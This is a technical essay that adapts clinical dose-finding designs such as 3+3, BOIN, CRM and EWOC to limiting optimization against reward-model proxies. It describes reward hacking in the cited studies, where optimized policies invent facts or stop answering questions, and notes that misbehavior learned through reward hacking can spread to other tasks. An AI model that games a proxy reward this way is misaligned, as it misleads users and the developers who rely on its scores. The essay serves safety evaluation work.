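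The results of Wang and colleagues roughly fit this rule. On the two reference policies' responses, their Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and training against it made invention more common. Their Llama proxy did not score invented details higher in the Qwen policy's responses, and invention became much rarer during training. They also measured how often a policy adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user. Neither proxy scored these responses much differently from others, and the rate stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting value.

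A dose-finding design that counted only invented facts would therefore keep recommending more optimization against the Llama proxy, even as the policy stopped answering questions. A composite event, such as "invents a fact or fails to answer an answerable question", would count both failures. Drug trials use composite definitions of toxicity for a similar reason.

The event must also be common enough to observe. *PRISM* tried to steer two models away from unsafe tool calls, but neither model made one in the 340 unsteered responses used to choose the steering strength, so its rule selected no steering. In a different set of 800 responses, the unsteered models made unsafe calls 2.4% and 1.0% of the time.

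### The unit of dose

On a best-of-n ladder, it makes little difference to the search whether the levels are measured by sample count or KL divergence, because both put the levels in the same order and some designs use only the order. The choice of unit matters more when a developer fits a curve to the levels or applies a limit found with one optimization method to another.

KL divergence measures how selective a policy is. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that if a policy takes the first sample that falls in some subset of responses, its divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. A policy that samples from only 1% of responses has a divergence of 4.6 nats, about the same as best-of-256, whether those are the top 1% or the 1% that contain a certain harmless phrase. Gao and colleagues similarly note that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting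 either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. This is one reason they advise against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Proxy reward could therefore serve as a unit of dose across methods, provided the proxy stays the same.

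In another example, the robot-training algorithm in *CriticHack* (2026) adjusted its step size to keep the divergence of each update near a fixed target. Policies trained on different rewards ended at similar distances from the initial policy, but their performance differed in ways that distance did not explain.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three kinds of optimization in an exact model with five possible outputs. The reference policy's true reward is 0.31. As optimization against one proxy increases, true reward under a flexible reweighting of the outputs, which stands in for training the weights, peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under best-of-n, it peaks at 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. Under a restricted family of policies, which stands in for changing the prompt, it reaches 0.60 at the family's limit. Much of this contrast comes from how far each method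 moves from the reference policy. At a divergence of about 1.2 nats, the three give 0.67, 0.68 and 0.60. The paper also warns that limiting the number of prompt edits does not limit divergence, because a one-line instruction can change behavior more than a long addition.

### The case for chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different unit, the chi-squared divergence:

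χ² = Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare responses more likely much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, a policy that gives a one-in-a-billion response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 511 for n = 1,024. A chi-squared budget could therefore allow best-of-1,024 and still rule out the policy in the example.

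Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy, so their guarantee concerns the break-even level rather than the peak. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages there. They prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The proxy can be written as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain therefore leaves at least the stated amount of true gain.

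The guarantee demands a very good proxy. If proxy scores are normally distributed, it shows that best-of-n does at least as well as the reference policy only when the correlation is at least

- 0.42 for n = 4,
- 0.76 for n = 16,
- 0.91 for n = 64,
- 0.97 for n = 256.

Even the two large reward models that Wang and colleagues used as their gold standard correlated at only 0.925 with each other. A real proxy may be safe well beyond these limits, because the theorem allows for the most damaging error consistent with the correlation. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the correlation, which takes gold labels to estimate.

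Experiments on language models give modest support for chi-squared divergence. With the best penalty strength for each method, the median true reward over five training runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty gave 9.16. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27.

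A larger difference appeared in tasks with many steps. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range by giving slightly less insulin at each step, even though every action looked normal. Penalizing divergence between individual actions did not improve on the reference policy. Penalizing divergence between the situations the policies reached worked much better, with either KL or chi-squared divergence. For single responses from a chatbot, the two approaches are equivalent. A developer training an agent over many steps should measure the dose by the situations the agent reaches as well as by its choices in each one.

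### A retrained proxy is a new drug

The tolerable dose of one drug is a poor guide to that of another, even in the same unit, and the same is true of proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also includes a second proxy, which overrates the most common of the five outputs. Best-of-3 has a divergence of 0.36 nats with either proxy, but it raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.57 with the first and lowers it to 0.10 with the second.

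Testing the proxy's accuracy will not reveal such a difference. The two proxies that pushed Wang and colleagues' policies toward opposite failures both agreed with the gold standard on 79.8% of held-out comparisons. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that the best penalty strength for best-of-n depended on how well the proxy correlated with the gold model. Chi-squared penalties do not remove the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes that Laidlaw and colleagues' method optimizes one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies with a similar correlation.

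A developer who retrains the reward model should therefore run a new trial. The old result can suggest where to start, but its labels don't measure the harm rates under the new reward model. Methods that retrain the reward model repeatedly need more gold labels, because each version needs its own.

### Who is harmed by an overdose

Phase I designs raise the dose cautiously because an overdose injures a patient. In offline scoring, labelers judge responses that no user will see, so the only harm from an overdose is that labelers may have to read unpleasant text. The labels used on an overdose still help to locate the limit. A developer can therefore start at a middle level or move up several levels at once.

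Caution also makes the search less accurate. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* reports that when its system was penalized for each toxicity, fewer patients suffered one, but the system identified the correct dose less often than standard designs. Without the penalty, its accuracy was in the same range as theirs, but more patients received unsafe doses. A developer who scores responses offline can usually choose accuracy over caution.

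In a live trial, any harm falls on users, so the case for overdose control is much the same as in medicine. Some developers can reduce the risk by running the new system in *shadow mode*, which records what it would have done without showing anyone the result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the healthcare provider Penda gave an AI adviser to some clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the others. Shadow mode can miss problems that arise only in use. At Penda, observers watching clinicians work found that slow computer systems were delaying the advice, which testing before deployment had not revealed.

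Training can also harm the model itself. Best-of-n leaves the reference policy unchanged, so a developer can go from n = 256 back to n = 16 at once. Training changes the weights, so the developer can go back only if an earlier checkpoint still exists. Even then, data from the overoptimized model may already be in later training sets. Misbehavior learned through reward hacking may also spread to other tasks. The developer should therefore save a checkpoint at each level and test it before training further.

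*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) offers a partial remedy by varying the strength of the KL penalty while the model generates text, which requires fewer retraining runs. In the ideal solution, if p is the optimized policy at penalty β and q is the reference policy, then q × (p/q)^λ, rescaled to sum to one, is the optimized policy at penalty β/λ. Setting λ to 0.5 is therefore equivalent to doubling the penalty. This is exact for whole responses but approximate when the model applies it one token at a time.

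### An example ladder

A made-up best-of-n ladder lets us compare designs on a problem with a known answer. The harm event is a high-scoring failure, and the target rate is 30%.

| Level | n | KL divergence (nats), at most | Hypothetical event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 3 | 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.17 | 30% |
| 5 | 256 | 4.55 | 45% |
| 6 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 60% |

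The highest tolerable level is level 4 (n = 64), which has a divergence budget of 3.17 nats. Half of the responses at level 1 score above the median, so an event rate of 5% means that 10% of those are unacceptable. That share falls to 8.5% at level 2 because light optimization improves the responses. From level 3 upward, the event rate is almost exactly the share of all responses that are unacceptable.

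A developer would not know any of these rates in advance, and a cohort of three labels gives only a rough estimate of them. Such a cohort contains no harm events 34% of the time at level 4 and 17% of the time at level 5, where the true rate is one and a half times the target.

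## Escalation by fixed rules: the 3+3 design and interval designs

The simplest dose-finding designs use a count of harm events to decide whether to move up or down the ladder. The developer writes the rules before collecting any labels and does not have to fit a curve. The 3+3 design, the most common in cancer trials, is easy to follow but tends to stop too low. Interval designs are almost as simple and let the developer choose the target rate.

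### The 3+3 design

At each level, the developer labels three responses and then follows these rules:

- If none is a harm event, go up one level.
- If one is a harm event, label three more responses at the same level. Go up if all three of these are clean, and otherwise stop.
- If two or three are harm events, stop.

The recommended level is the last one passed. Burnett and colleagues describe a stomach cancer trial that ran this way. One patient had a dose-limiting toxicity at the second dose, 500 milligrams per square meter of body surface a day. Three more patients took the same dose without a dose-limiting toxicity, so the investigators went up to 750 milligrams. Two patients had dose-limiting toxicities at that dose, so the investigators stopped and recommended 500.

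Suppose each response at a level is a harm event with probability p, independently of the others. The first three labels are all clean with probability (1 − p)³. Exactly one of them is a harm event with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three are then all clean with probability (1 − p)³. The chance of passing the level is therefore

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

A search recommends a given level only if it passes that level and every level below it, then fails at the next one. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula, which multiplies the probabilities of these outcomes. The table applies the formula to the example ladder, where the target rate is 30% and level 4 is correct.

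| Level | Event rate | Chance of reaching it | Chance of passing it once there | Chance that it is the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (n = 1) | 5% | 100% | 97% | 6% |
| 2 (n = 4) | 8% | 97% | 94% | 17% |
| 3 (n = 16) | 15% | 91% | 81% | 38% |
| 4 (n = 64) | 30% | 74% | 49% | 28% |
| 5 (n = 256) | 45% | 37% | 23% | 8% |
| 6 (n = 1,024) | 60% | 9% | 8% | 1% |

In the remaining 3% of searches, even level 1 fails and the design recommends no level. The design picks the correct level 28% of the time, a lower level or none 63%, and a higher one 9%. With six levels, a search takes about 16 labels on average and at most 36, so even a budget of 50 labels would not be fully used.

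### No target rate and no memory

The 3+3 rules do not use a target rate. If the developer lowered the target from 30% to 15%, level 3 would become the correct answer, but the recommendations would not change, and 37% of them would now be too high. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs*, put the rules' implicit target at roughly 17% to 26%.

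The result also depends on how closely the developer spaces the levels, because each extra level is another chance to stop. If the developer adds a level at n = 32 with an event rate of 22%, the chance of recommending n = 64 drops from 28% to 19%, although nothing about n = 64 has changed.

Other cohort sizes suit other targets. One version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list has an implicit target of 25% to 31%. The developer labels four responses. If one or two are harm events, the developer labels four more and goes up a level if at most two of the eight are harm events. On the example ladder, this version picks level 4 in 38% of cases, a lower level or none in 50% and a higher level in 12%, using about 26 labels on average. That is a clear improvement, but the developer still can't choose an arbitrary target.

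Each decision also uses at most six labels from a single level. At level 4, two or more of the first three labels are harm events 22% of the time. The search then ends, no matter how few harm events occurred at lower levels, and the developer never goes back to check whether the result was bad luck. This might be acceptable in a trial that can enroll only 20 patients, but it makes little sense for a developer with 200 labels left.

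### Accelerated titration

Starting far below the limit wastes labels on levels that are almost certainly safe. *Accelerated titration* reduces this waste by testing one patient per dose until the first toxicity. In the simple version, investigators then treat two more patients at that dose and continue with the 3+3 rules. Saxena and colleagues describe a fuller version in which two moderate toxicities also end the single-patient phase, and patients who tolerate their dose can later receive a higher one. In reward optimization, the equivalent of giving the same patient a higher dose would be labeling responses to the same prompt at successive levels.

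On the example ladder, the simple version needs only about 9 labels on average. It picks level 4 slightly more often than the 3+3 design does (30% of the time), but it picks a higher level 32% of the time, compared with 9% for the 3+3 design. A single label at level 5 is clean more often than not, so the search can easily go above the limit and may then recommend a level based on only one label there. A developer who uses the fast phase should use it only to find a starting point, and collect more labels before choosing a level.

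### Interval designs and BOIN

An interval design compares the share of harm events at the current level with two boundaries, one on each side of the target rate. The next cohort goes one level up if the share is at or below the lower boundary, goes one level down if it is above the upper boundary, and otherwise stays at the same level. The share covers all labels collected at that level, including those from earlier visits.

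The choice of boundaries is the main difficulty. Liu and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, chose them to make wrong moves as rare as possible. They published the design in 2015 as the *Bayesian optimal interval design*, or BOIN. It considers three possible values for the true event rate at the current level:

- φ, the target rate, where the right decision is to stay,
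- φ₁, a rate low enough that the right decision is to go up,
- φ₂, a rate high enough that the right decision is to go down.

By default, φ₁ is 0.6φ and φ₂ is 1.4φ. With a target of 30%, these are 18% and 42%. If the three values are equally likely beforehand, the boundaries that minimize the probability of a wrong decision are

lower boundary = ln[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / ln[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))],

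upper boundary = ln[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / ln[φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂))].

Each boundary is the observed share at which two of the values make the data equally likely. If m of N labels are harm events, the probability of that result is proportional to φ₁ᵐ(1 − φ₁)ᴺ⁻ᵐ when the true rate is φ₁, and to φᵐ(1 − φ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ when it is φ. Setting these two expressions equal and solving for m/N gives the lower boundary. N cancels, so the same boundaries apply however many labels the level has. For a 30% target, the boundaries are 0.236 and 0.358.

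Since the number of harm events must be a whole number, the developer can turn the boundaries into a table before the search begins.

| Harm events at the current level | After 3 labels | After 6 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | go up | go up |
| 1 | stay | go up |
| 2 | go down | stay |
| 3 | go down and drop the level | go down |
| 4 or more | – | go down and drop the level |

Up to the first six labels, these moves resemble the 3+3 rules. However, a bad cohort moves the search down one level instead of ending it, and the search continues until the developer has used the planned number of labels.

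"Optimal" here means only that no other boundaries give fewer wrong decisions on average over the three values. The decision is still wrong 54% of the time with three labels and 49% with six. Most of these mistakes are recoverable, because the search can return to a level. The boundaries minimize errors in the next move, which does not necessarily minimize errors in the final recommendation.

### Dropping a level and choosing the final one

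BOIN has a separate rule for levels that are very likely too high. If a level has at least three labels and the probability that its event rate exceeds the target is above 95%, the developer drops that level and every higher one for the rest of the search. If this happens at level 1, the search ends without a recommendation.

The calculation treats every event rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first label. After m harm events in N labels, the probability that the rate exceeds φ equals the probability of at most m heads in N + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability φ. With a 30% target, two harm events in three labels give 92%, so the level stays available. Three in three give 99% and four in six give 97%, so either result removes the level.

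Despite its 95% threshold, the rule can remove a tolerable level more than 5% of the time. If the developer collects six labels at level 4, where the true rate equals the target, and checks after three and after six, the rule removes the level 8% of the time. The same two checks remove level 5 only 27% of the time, although it should be removed. With so few labels, the rule catches extreme cases, and the developer relies on the ordinary moves for the rest.

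When the labels run out, the developer estimates each level's event rate and smooths the estimates so that they never fall as the level rises. This smoothing, *isotonic regression*, replaces neighboring estimates that are in the wrong order with their weighted average. Suppose a search ends with 2 harm events in 9 labels at level 3, 3 in 15 at level 4 and 5 in 9 at level 5. The estimate falls from 22% at level 3 to 20% at level 4, so both become 5/24, or 21%. BOIN selects the level whose smoothed rate is closest to the target. Levels 3 and 4 tie, and BOIN chooses the higher level when tied rates are below the target, so it recommends level 4.

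The level whose rate is closest to the target can exceed it. With a 30% target, for example, BOIN is designed to select a level with a true rate of 33% over a neighboring level with a true rate of 20%. A developer who treats the target as a ceiling can instead choose the highest level whose smoothed rate is no more than 30%. But this rule will reject a level whose true rate is exactly 30% about half the time, because its smoothed rate will be too high.

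### mTPI and its successors

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2010) proposed an earlier design, usually called mTPI, in *A modified toxicity probability interval method for dose-finding trials*. It also divides the possible event rates into three ranges, for example below 25%, 25% to 35%, and above 35%. The developer uses the labels at the current level to calculate the probability that the true rate lies in each range, then divides each probability by the width of its range. The range with the largest result determines the move.

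Dividing by width can produce odd decisions. After three harm events in six labels, the true rate has an 80% probability of being above 35% and only a 13% probability of being between 25% and 35%. But the upper range is 0.65 wide and the middle range is 0.10 wide, so dividing gives 1.23 for the upper range and 1.29 for the middle one. Because the middle range has the larger result, mTPI stays at a level where half of the labeled responses were harm events, while BOIN goes down.

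The *keyboard* design avoids this problem by dividing the scale into ranges of equal width, called keys. The search goes up if the most probable key is below the target key, down if it is above, and otherwise stays at the current level. After three harm events in six labels, the most probable key is 45% to 55%, so the search goes down. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, note that this design is equivalent to mTPI-2, another revision of mTPI. The developer can tabulate the decisions of all these designs in advance. With only a few possible counts at each level, the tables agree on most moves.

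### Coherence

In *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies*, Cheung (2005) calls a design *coherent* if it never escalates right after a patient has a toxicity and never de-escalates right after a patient has none. Doctors would probably expect any design to meet this condition. For cohorts, the condition depends on whether the latest cohort's event rate is above or below the target.

BOIN does not meet this condition. Suppose a level gives no harm events in its first three labels, and the search goes up and later returns. If one of the next three labels is a harm event, that cohort's rate is 33%, above the target. But the level's total is only one in six, so the search goes up again. Liu and Yuan prove a weaker property called *long-memory coherence*. Under this property, the search never goes up while the share of harm events among all labels at the current level is above the target,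 and never goes down while that share is below it. This follows because BOIN has one boundary on each side of the target.

The difference matters most when the developer decides after every label. If the first label at a level is a harm event, the search moves down a level. If the search later returns and the second label is clean, half the labels there are still harm events, so it moves down again right after a good result. Wages, Iasonos and colleagues (2020), in *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding*, simulated a trial of 36 patients, deciding after each one. Under both BOIN and the keyboard design, 13 of the 36 decisions were incoherent. In a larger set of simulated trials with 30 patients each, the chance of at least one incoherent decision was above 75%.

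Cheung's condition is meant to protect the next patient. When a developer scores responses offline, an incoherent move harms nobody, and it makes sense to use all the labels at a level rather than only the latest. In a live trial, the developer would have to explain why users got a more heavily optimized model right after a failure. The developer could forbid such moves, or use larger cohorts, which would make them less common.

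### Convergence

Oron and Hoff (2009), in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Phase I Designs*, proved that interval designs eventually settle on the maximum tolerated dose under fairly general conditions. Liu and Yuan apply this result to BOIN. If exactly one level has a true event rate between the two boundaries, the search will settle on that level with enough labels. On the example ladder, only level 4 qualifies. If several levels qualify, the search settles on one of them, though not necessarily the best. If none does, it moves back and forth between the levels on either side of the target. This would happen if the developer left out n = 64, because the rates at n = 16 and n = 256 are 15% and 45%. These results apply to the basic moves without the 95% rule, which could remove the right level by chance when used repeatedly.

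Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2011) generated a varied set of toxicity curves in *Dose-Finding Designs*, and fewer than half met the conditions for interval designs to converge.

The search also converges slowly. With 30 labels at a level whose true rate is exactly 30%, the observed share falls outside BOIN's boundaries 55% of the time, and with 100 labels it does so about 19% of the time. A developer with 50 to 300 labels should therefore not expect the search to settle, and the final choice will depend on the smoothed estimates.

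### BOIN's standing with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designated BOIN "fit-for-purpose" on December 10, 2021. The designation is public and meant to encourage drug developers to use BOIN, but it does not rank BOIN above other designs. The FDA writes in its *Determination Letter* that BOIN generally performed well in the simulations submitted to it, and that other designs may have too. The designation covers only the version described here, with three single values for the event rate and equal prior probabilities.

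The review also found mistakes in the 2015 paper. Gao, Fernandes and Klein, in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, showed that its formula for the probability of a wrong decision did not hold in general. The corrected rule moves down only when the observed share is above the upper boundary, whereas the original rule also moved down when the two were equal. Liu and Yuan write in their erratum that this does not affect practice, because the observed share will almost never equal the boundary exactly. The reviewers agreed that the decisions in the submitted simulations would not change.

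The agency warns that BOIN may be inaccurate if toxicity does not rise steadily with the dose, which applies directly to reward optimization. If a developer counted losses to a fresh reference response as toxicities, the rate would start at 50%, and BOIN would drop level 1 and end the search within the first six labels 36% of the time, even if more optimization would have improved the responses.

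The agency also warns about toxicities that appear late. In their 2022 overview, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe TITE-BOIN, a version of BOIN that allows decisions while some patients are still under observation. It pauses enrollment when more than half of the outcomes at the current dose are pending. TITE-BOIN could suit a live trial in which some failures take weeks to appear.

### Using these rules with gold labels

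The main advantage of an interval design for a team that checks a model with gold labels is that the team has the table before it sees any results, so nobody can decide after a disappointing cohort to try the next level anyway. An engineer can apply the table without statistical software, and a reviewer can check every decision from the counts alone.

The rules also work when a cohort differs from its planned size. If labelers return four usable labels instead of three, the developer compares the new share with the same boundaries. *Evaluation of deviation from planned cohort size* reports that only 10 of 45 published trials kept strictly to their planned cohort sizes. In simulations, random departures from the plan lowered BOIN's rate of correct selection by less than one percentage point. The developer can also use larger cohorts, which makes sense when labels arrive in batches.

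A version called MT-BOIN tracks two kinds of harm, each with its own target rate. The search moves up a level only if both observed rates are at or below their lower boundaries, and moves down if either is above its upper boundary. At the end, the developer takes the lower of the levels recommended for the two harms. A developer could set a lower target rate for invented facts than for unanswered questions, instead of counting both as the same event.

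The main drawback is that each move ignores the labels from other levels. Suppose two of three labels at level 5 were harm events, and level 4 then has one harm event in six labels. Under the table, the search returns to level 5 because the decision uses only the count at level 4. Someone looking at all the labels might prefer to stay at level 4. Labels from other levels do have some effect outside these moves, since the 95% rule uses the labels at one level to remove higher levels, and the final smoothing uses every label.

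Liu and Yuan found in simulations that this loss had little effect on average. They suggest that a design using all the data must assume a curve, and that errors in the curve can cancel out the benefit. This argument is weaker if a developer has good reason to expect a certain shape, for example from a similar model. Even without such knowledge, the number of labels near the limit restricts how accurately any design can estimate the event rate there. If 25 of a 50-label budget go to level 4 and its true event rate is 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the final estimate could easily be 21% or 39%. BOIN also sets no explicit limit on the chance that the recommended level's true event rate exceeds the target.

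## Escalation by a fitted model: the continual reassessment method and overdose control

BOIN chooses each move using only the labels at one level. A design that fits a curve to all the labels can also use three clean responses at n = 16 to estimate the event rates at n = 4 and n = 64. The *continual reassessment method* uses the curve to find the level whose event rate is nearest the target. *Escalation with overdose control* (EWOC) uses it to limit the probability that the next level is too high.

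### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced the method in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that a phase I trial should find the dose with the target toxicity rate and give patients the dose that seems closest to it given all the evidence so far. They thought the exact shape of the dose–toxicity curve mattered little.

O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, describe the usual version. Before the trial, the investigators guess the event rate at each level. If g is the guess for a level, the model says that the true rate there is

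event rate = gᵇ,

where the exponent b is the same for every level and is the only unknown. If b is 1, the guesses are right. A larger b lowers every rate and a smaller b raises every rate. Suppose the guesses are the example ladder's rates of 5%, 8%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. With b = 2, the rates at levels 4 to 6 become 9%, 20% and 36%, so level 6 is nearest to a 30% target. With b = 0.5, level 2 already has a rate of 28%.

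The developer starts with a prior distribution for b. After each cohort, the developer updates it with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each value of b by the probability of all the labels so far given that value, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Averaging gᵇ over the updated distribution gives an estimated event rate for every level, including levels with no labels. The developer assigns the next cohort to the level whose estimate is nearest the target, or recommends that level if the labels have run out.

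O'Quigley and Conaway give an example with 16 patients, six levels and a 20% target. The guessed toxicity rates were 4%, 7%, 20%, 35%, 55% and 70%, and the true rates were 3%, 22%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%, so level 2 was correct. Instead of a prior, this version uses the value of b that makes the data most probable, which exists only after at least one patient has had a toxicity and at least one has not. Until then, the trial treated patients in groups of three, each group one level higher than the last. Nobody had a toxicity at levels 1 and 2, but two of the three patients at level 3 did. The best-fitting b was 0.715, which gave estimated rates of 10%, 15% and 32% at the first three levels. The remaining seven patients received level 2. At the end, the estimated rate there was 21%, with a 90% interval from 7% to 39%.

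A one-parameter curve cannot fit every ladder, but the method needs a good fit only near the target. As the search settles on one level, nearly all the labels come from that level, and they determine only its rate. A two-parameter curve could pass through that rate with any slope. O'Quigley and Conaway warn that a two-parameter version may work at first, while the prior stabilizes it, and then behave erratically as the data accumulate.

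### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed EWOC in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (1998) to address the risk of overdosing directly. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, explain the standard form, which does use two unknowns. The event rate at dose x is

p(x) = exp(β₀ + β₁x) / [1 + exp(β₀ + β₁x)],

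with β₁ above zero so that harm rises with the dose. Under this model, the *logit* of the event rate, ln[p/(1 − p)], is a straight line in x. For best-of-n, x could be ln n. The logit of the example ladder's rates rises by between 0.5 and 0.9 at each level, so a straight line fits them fairly well.

If θ is the target rate, the highest tolerable dose is

γ = [ln(θ/(1 − θ)) − β₀] / β₁.

Tighiouart and Rogatko rewrite the model in terms of γ and the event rate at the lowest dose, because clinicians find these easier to judge than β₀ and β₁. The investigators choose a prior for both and update it after each patient or cohort. This gives a *posterior distribution* for γ, which describes how probable each possible limit is given the prior, the model and the data.

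The next dose is the α-quantile of the posterior distribution of γ, so it has probability α of being above γ. The *feasibility bound* α is often 0.25. A smaller bound makes the search more cautious, and a bound of 0.5 gives the median.

The same rule follows from treating an overdose as worse than an underdose. Suppose the loss is 1 − α for each unit above γ and α for each unit below, and the current dose has probability P of being too high. Raising the dose by a small amount δ adds (1 − α)δ to the loss if the dose was already too high and subtracts αδ if it was too low. The expected increase and decrease are equal when (1 − α)P = α(1 − P), which means P = α. A bound of 0.25 therefore suits a developer who considers going one unit too high three times as bad as stopping one unit too low.

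On a ladder with fixed levels, the strict version of the rule chooses the highest level whose probability of being too high is at most α. Among looser versions, Tighiouart and Rogatko allow a small tolerance above the bound, and others choose the level nearest to the quantile, even if that level is above the quantile.

### One update by hand

A simplified model with six hypotheses shows how both methods work. Under each hypothesis, a different level of the example ladder has the 30% event rate and is therefore the highest tolerable one. The rest of the curve shifts with it. For example, if level 3 is the highest tolerable level, the rates at levels 1 to 6 are 8%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%. Where the shifted curve extends past the original ladder, the rate is 3% below the bottom and 75% above the top. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/6.

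Before any labels, level 2 has a 17% chance of being too high and level 3 has a 33% chance. With a bound of 25%, EWOC starts at level 2. Suppose the first three labels at that level are clean. The chance of being too high is then 14% for level 3 and 31% for level 4, so the search moves to level 3, where one of the next three labels is a harm event.

Under each hypothesis, the probability of these results is

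(1 − p₂)³ × 3p₃(1 − p₃)²,

where p₂ and p₃ are the event rates at levels 2 and 3. Because the hypotheses were equally likely at first, dividing each result by their total gives the updated probabilities.

| Highest tolerable level | Rate at level 2 | Rate at level 3 | Probability of the labels | Updated probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60% | 0.048 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 0.140 | 14% |
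| 3 | 15% | 30% | 0.271 | 27% |
| 4 | 8% | 15% | 0.253 | 25% |
| 5 | 5% | 8% | 0.174 | 17% |
| 6 | 3% | 5% | 0.124 | 12% |

A level is too high if it is above the highest tolerable level. The probability that level 4 is too high is the sum of the probabilities in the first three rows. The estimated event rate at a level is the average of its rates under the six hypotheses, weighted by the hypotheses' updated probabilities.

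| Level | Probability that it is too high | Estimated event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 71% | 48% |
| 6 | 88% | 61% |

EWOC stays at level 3, because the probability that level 4 is too high is well over the 25% bound. The reassessment method moves to level 4, because the estimated rate there, 35%, is closer to the target than the 23% at level 3. The reassessment method happens to be right on the example ladder, where level 4 is the correct choice. If three more labels at level 3 were clean, the probability that level 4 is too high would fall to 23%, and EWOC would move up to level 4 too.

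The reassessment method moved up to level 4 even though one of the three labels at level 3 was a harm event. Its estimates had already favored level 4 after the three clean labels at level 2, and one harm event was not enough to change them much. The search went to level 3 only because the developer did not let it skip a level. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that the unmodified method is coherent, but that adding rules such as the ban on skipping levels can make it incoherent.

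### What the 25% bound covers

*Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) describes EWOC's defining property as an expected share of overdosed patients equal to α. This share is an average over the prior. If a developer ran many searches whose true limits were distributed according to the prior, and whose curves all fitted the model, at most about a quarter of the labels would come from levels that were too high. The share is not capped for any particular model. In the example, EWOC starts at level 2 because the chance of overdose there is only 17%, but if level 1 is the true limit, the first cohort is certain to be overdosed.

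A different prior can change the decision even when the labels are the same. Suppose the developer is optimistic and gives the six hypotheses prior probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%. After the same six labels, the probability that level 4 is too high is 21% instead of 45%. EWOC now moves up because 21% is within the 25% bound, which the search with the original prior also met.

The model matters most for levels that have no labels yet. In the example, every number for level 4 comes from the assumption that the curve keeps its shape when it shifts. If a defect in the proxy's highest scores made the event rate jump between n = 16 and n = 64, we could not detect the jump from the six labels at lower levels.

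Moderate errors in the shape seem to do less damage. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, simulated trials in which the true curve was not logistic. EWOC with a fixed bound of 0.25 still gave the smallest share of overdoses among the versions they tried. Both alternative curves rose smoothly, so the simulations provide little evidence about curves with sudden jumps.

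The range of the prior is another assumption. The six hypotheses leave out the cases where even level 1 is too high or where every level is well below the unsafe range. Tighiouart and Rogatko point out that if the prior puts an upper limit on γ and the true value lies above it, escalation slows and the search never reaches the target.

### Whether the search finds the right level

A design is *consistent* if its recommendation is certain to settle on the right level as the number of labels grows. Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that the reassessment method is consistent under a strict condition, which O'Quigley and Conaway restate. For every level on the ladder, the value of b that makes the curve pass through the true event rate at that level must also make the curve come closest to the target at the correct level.

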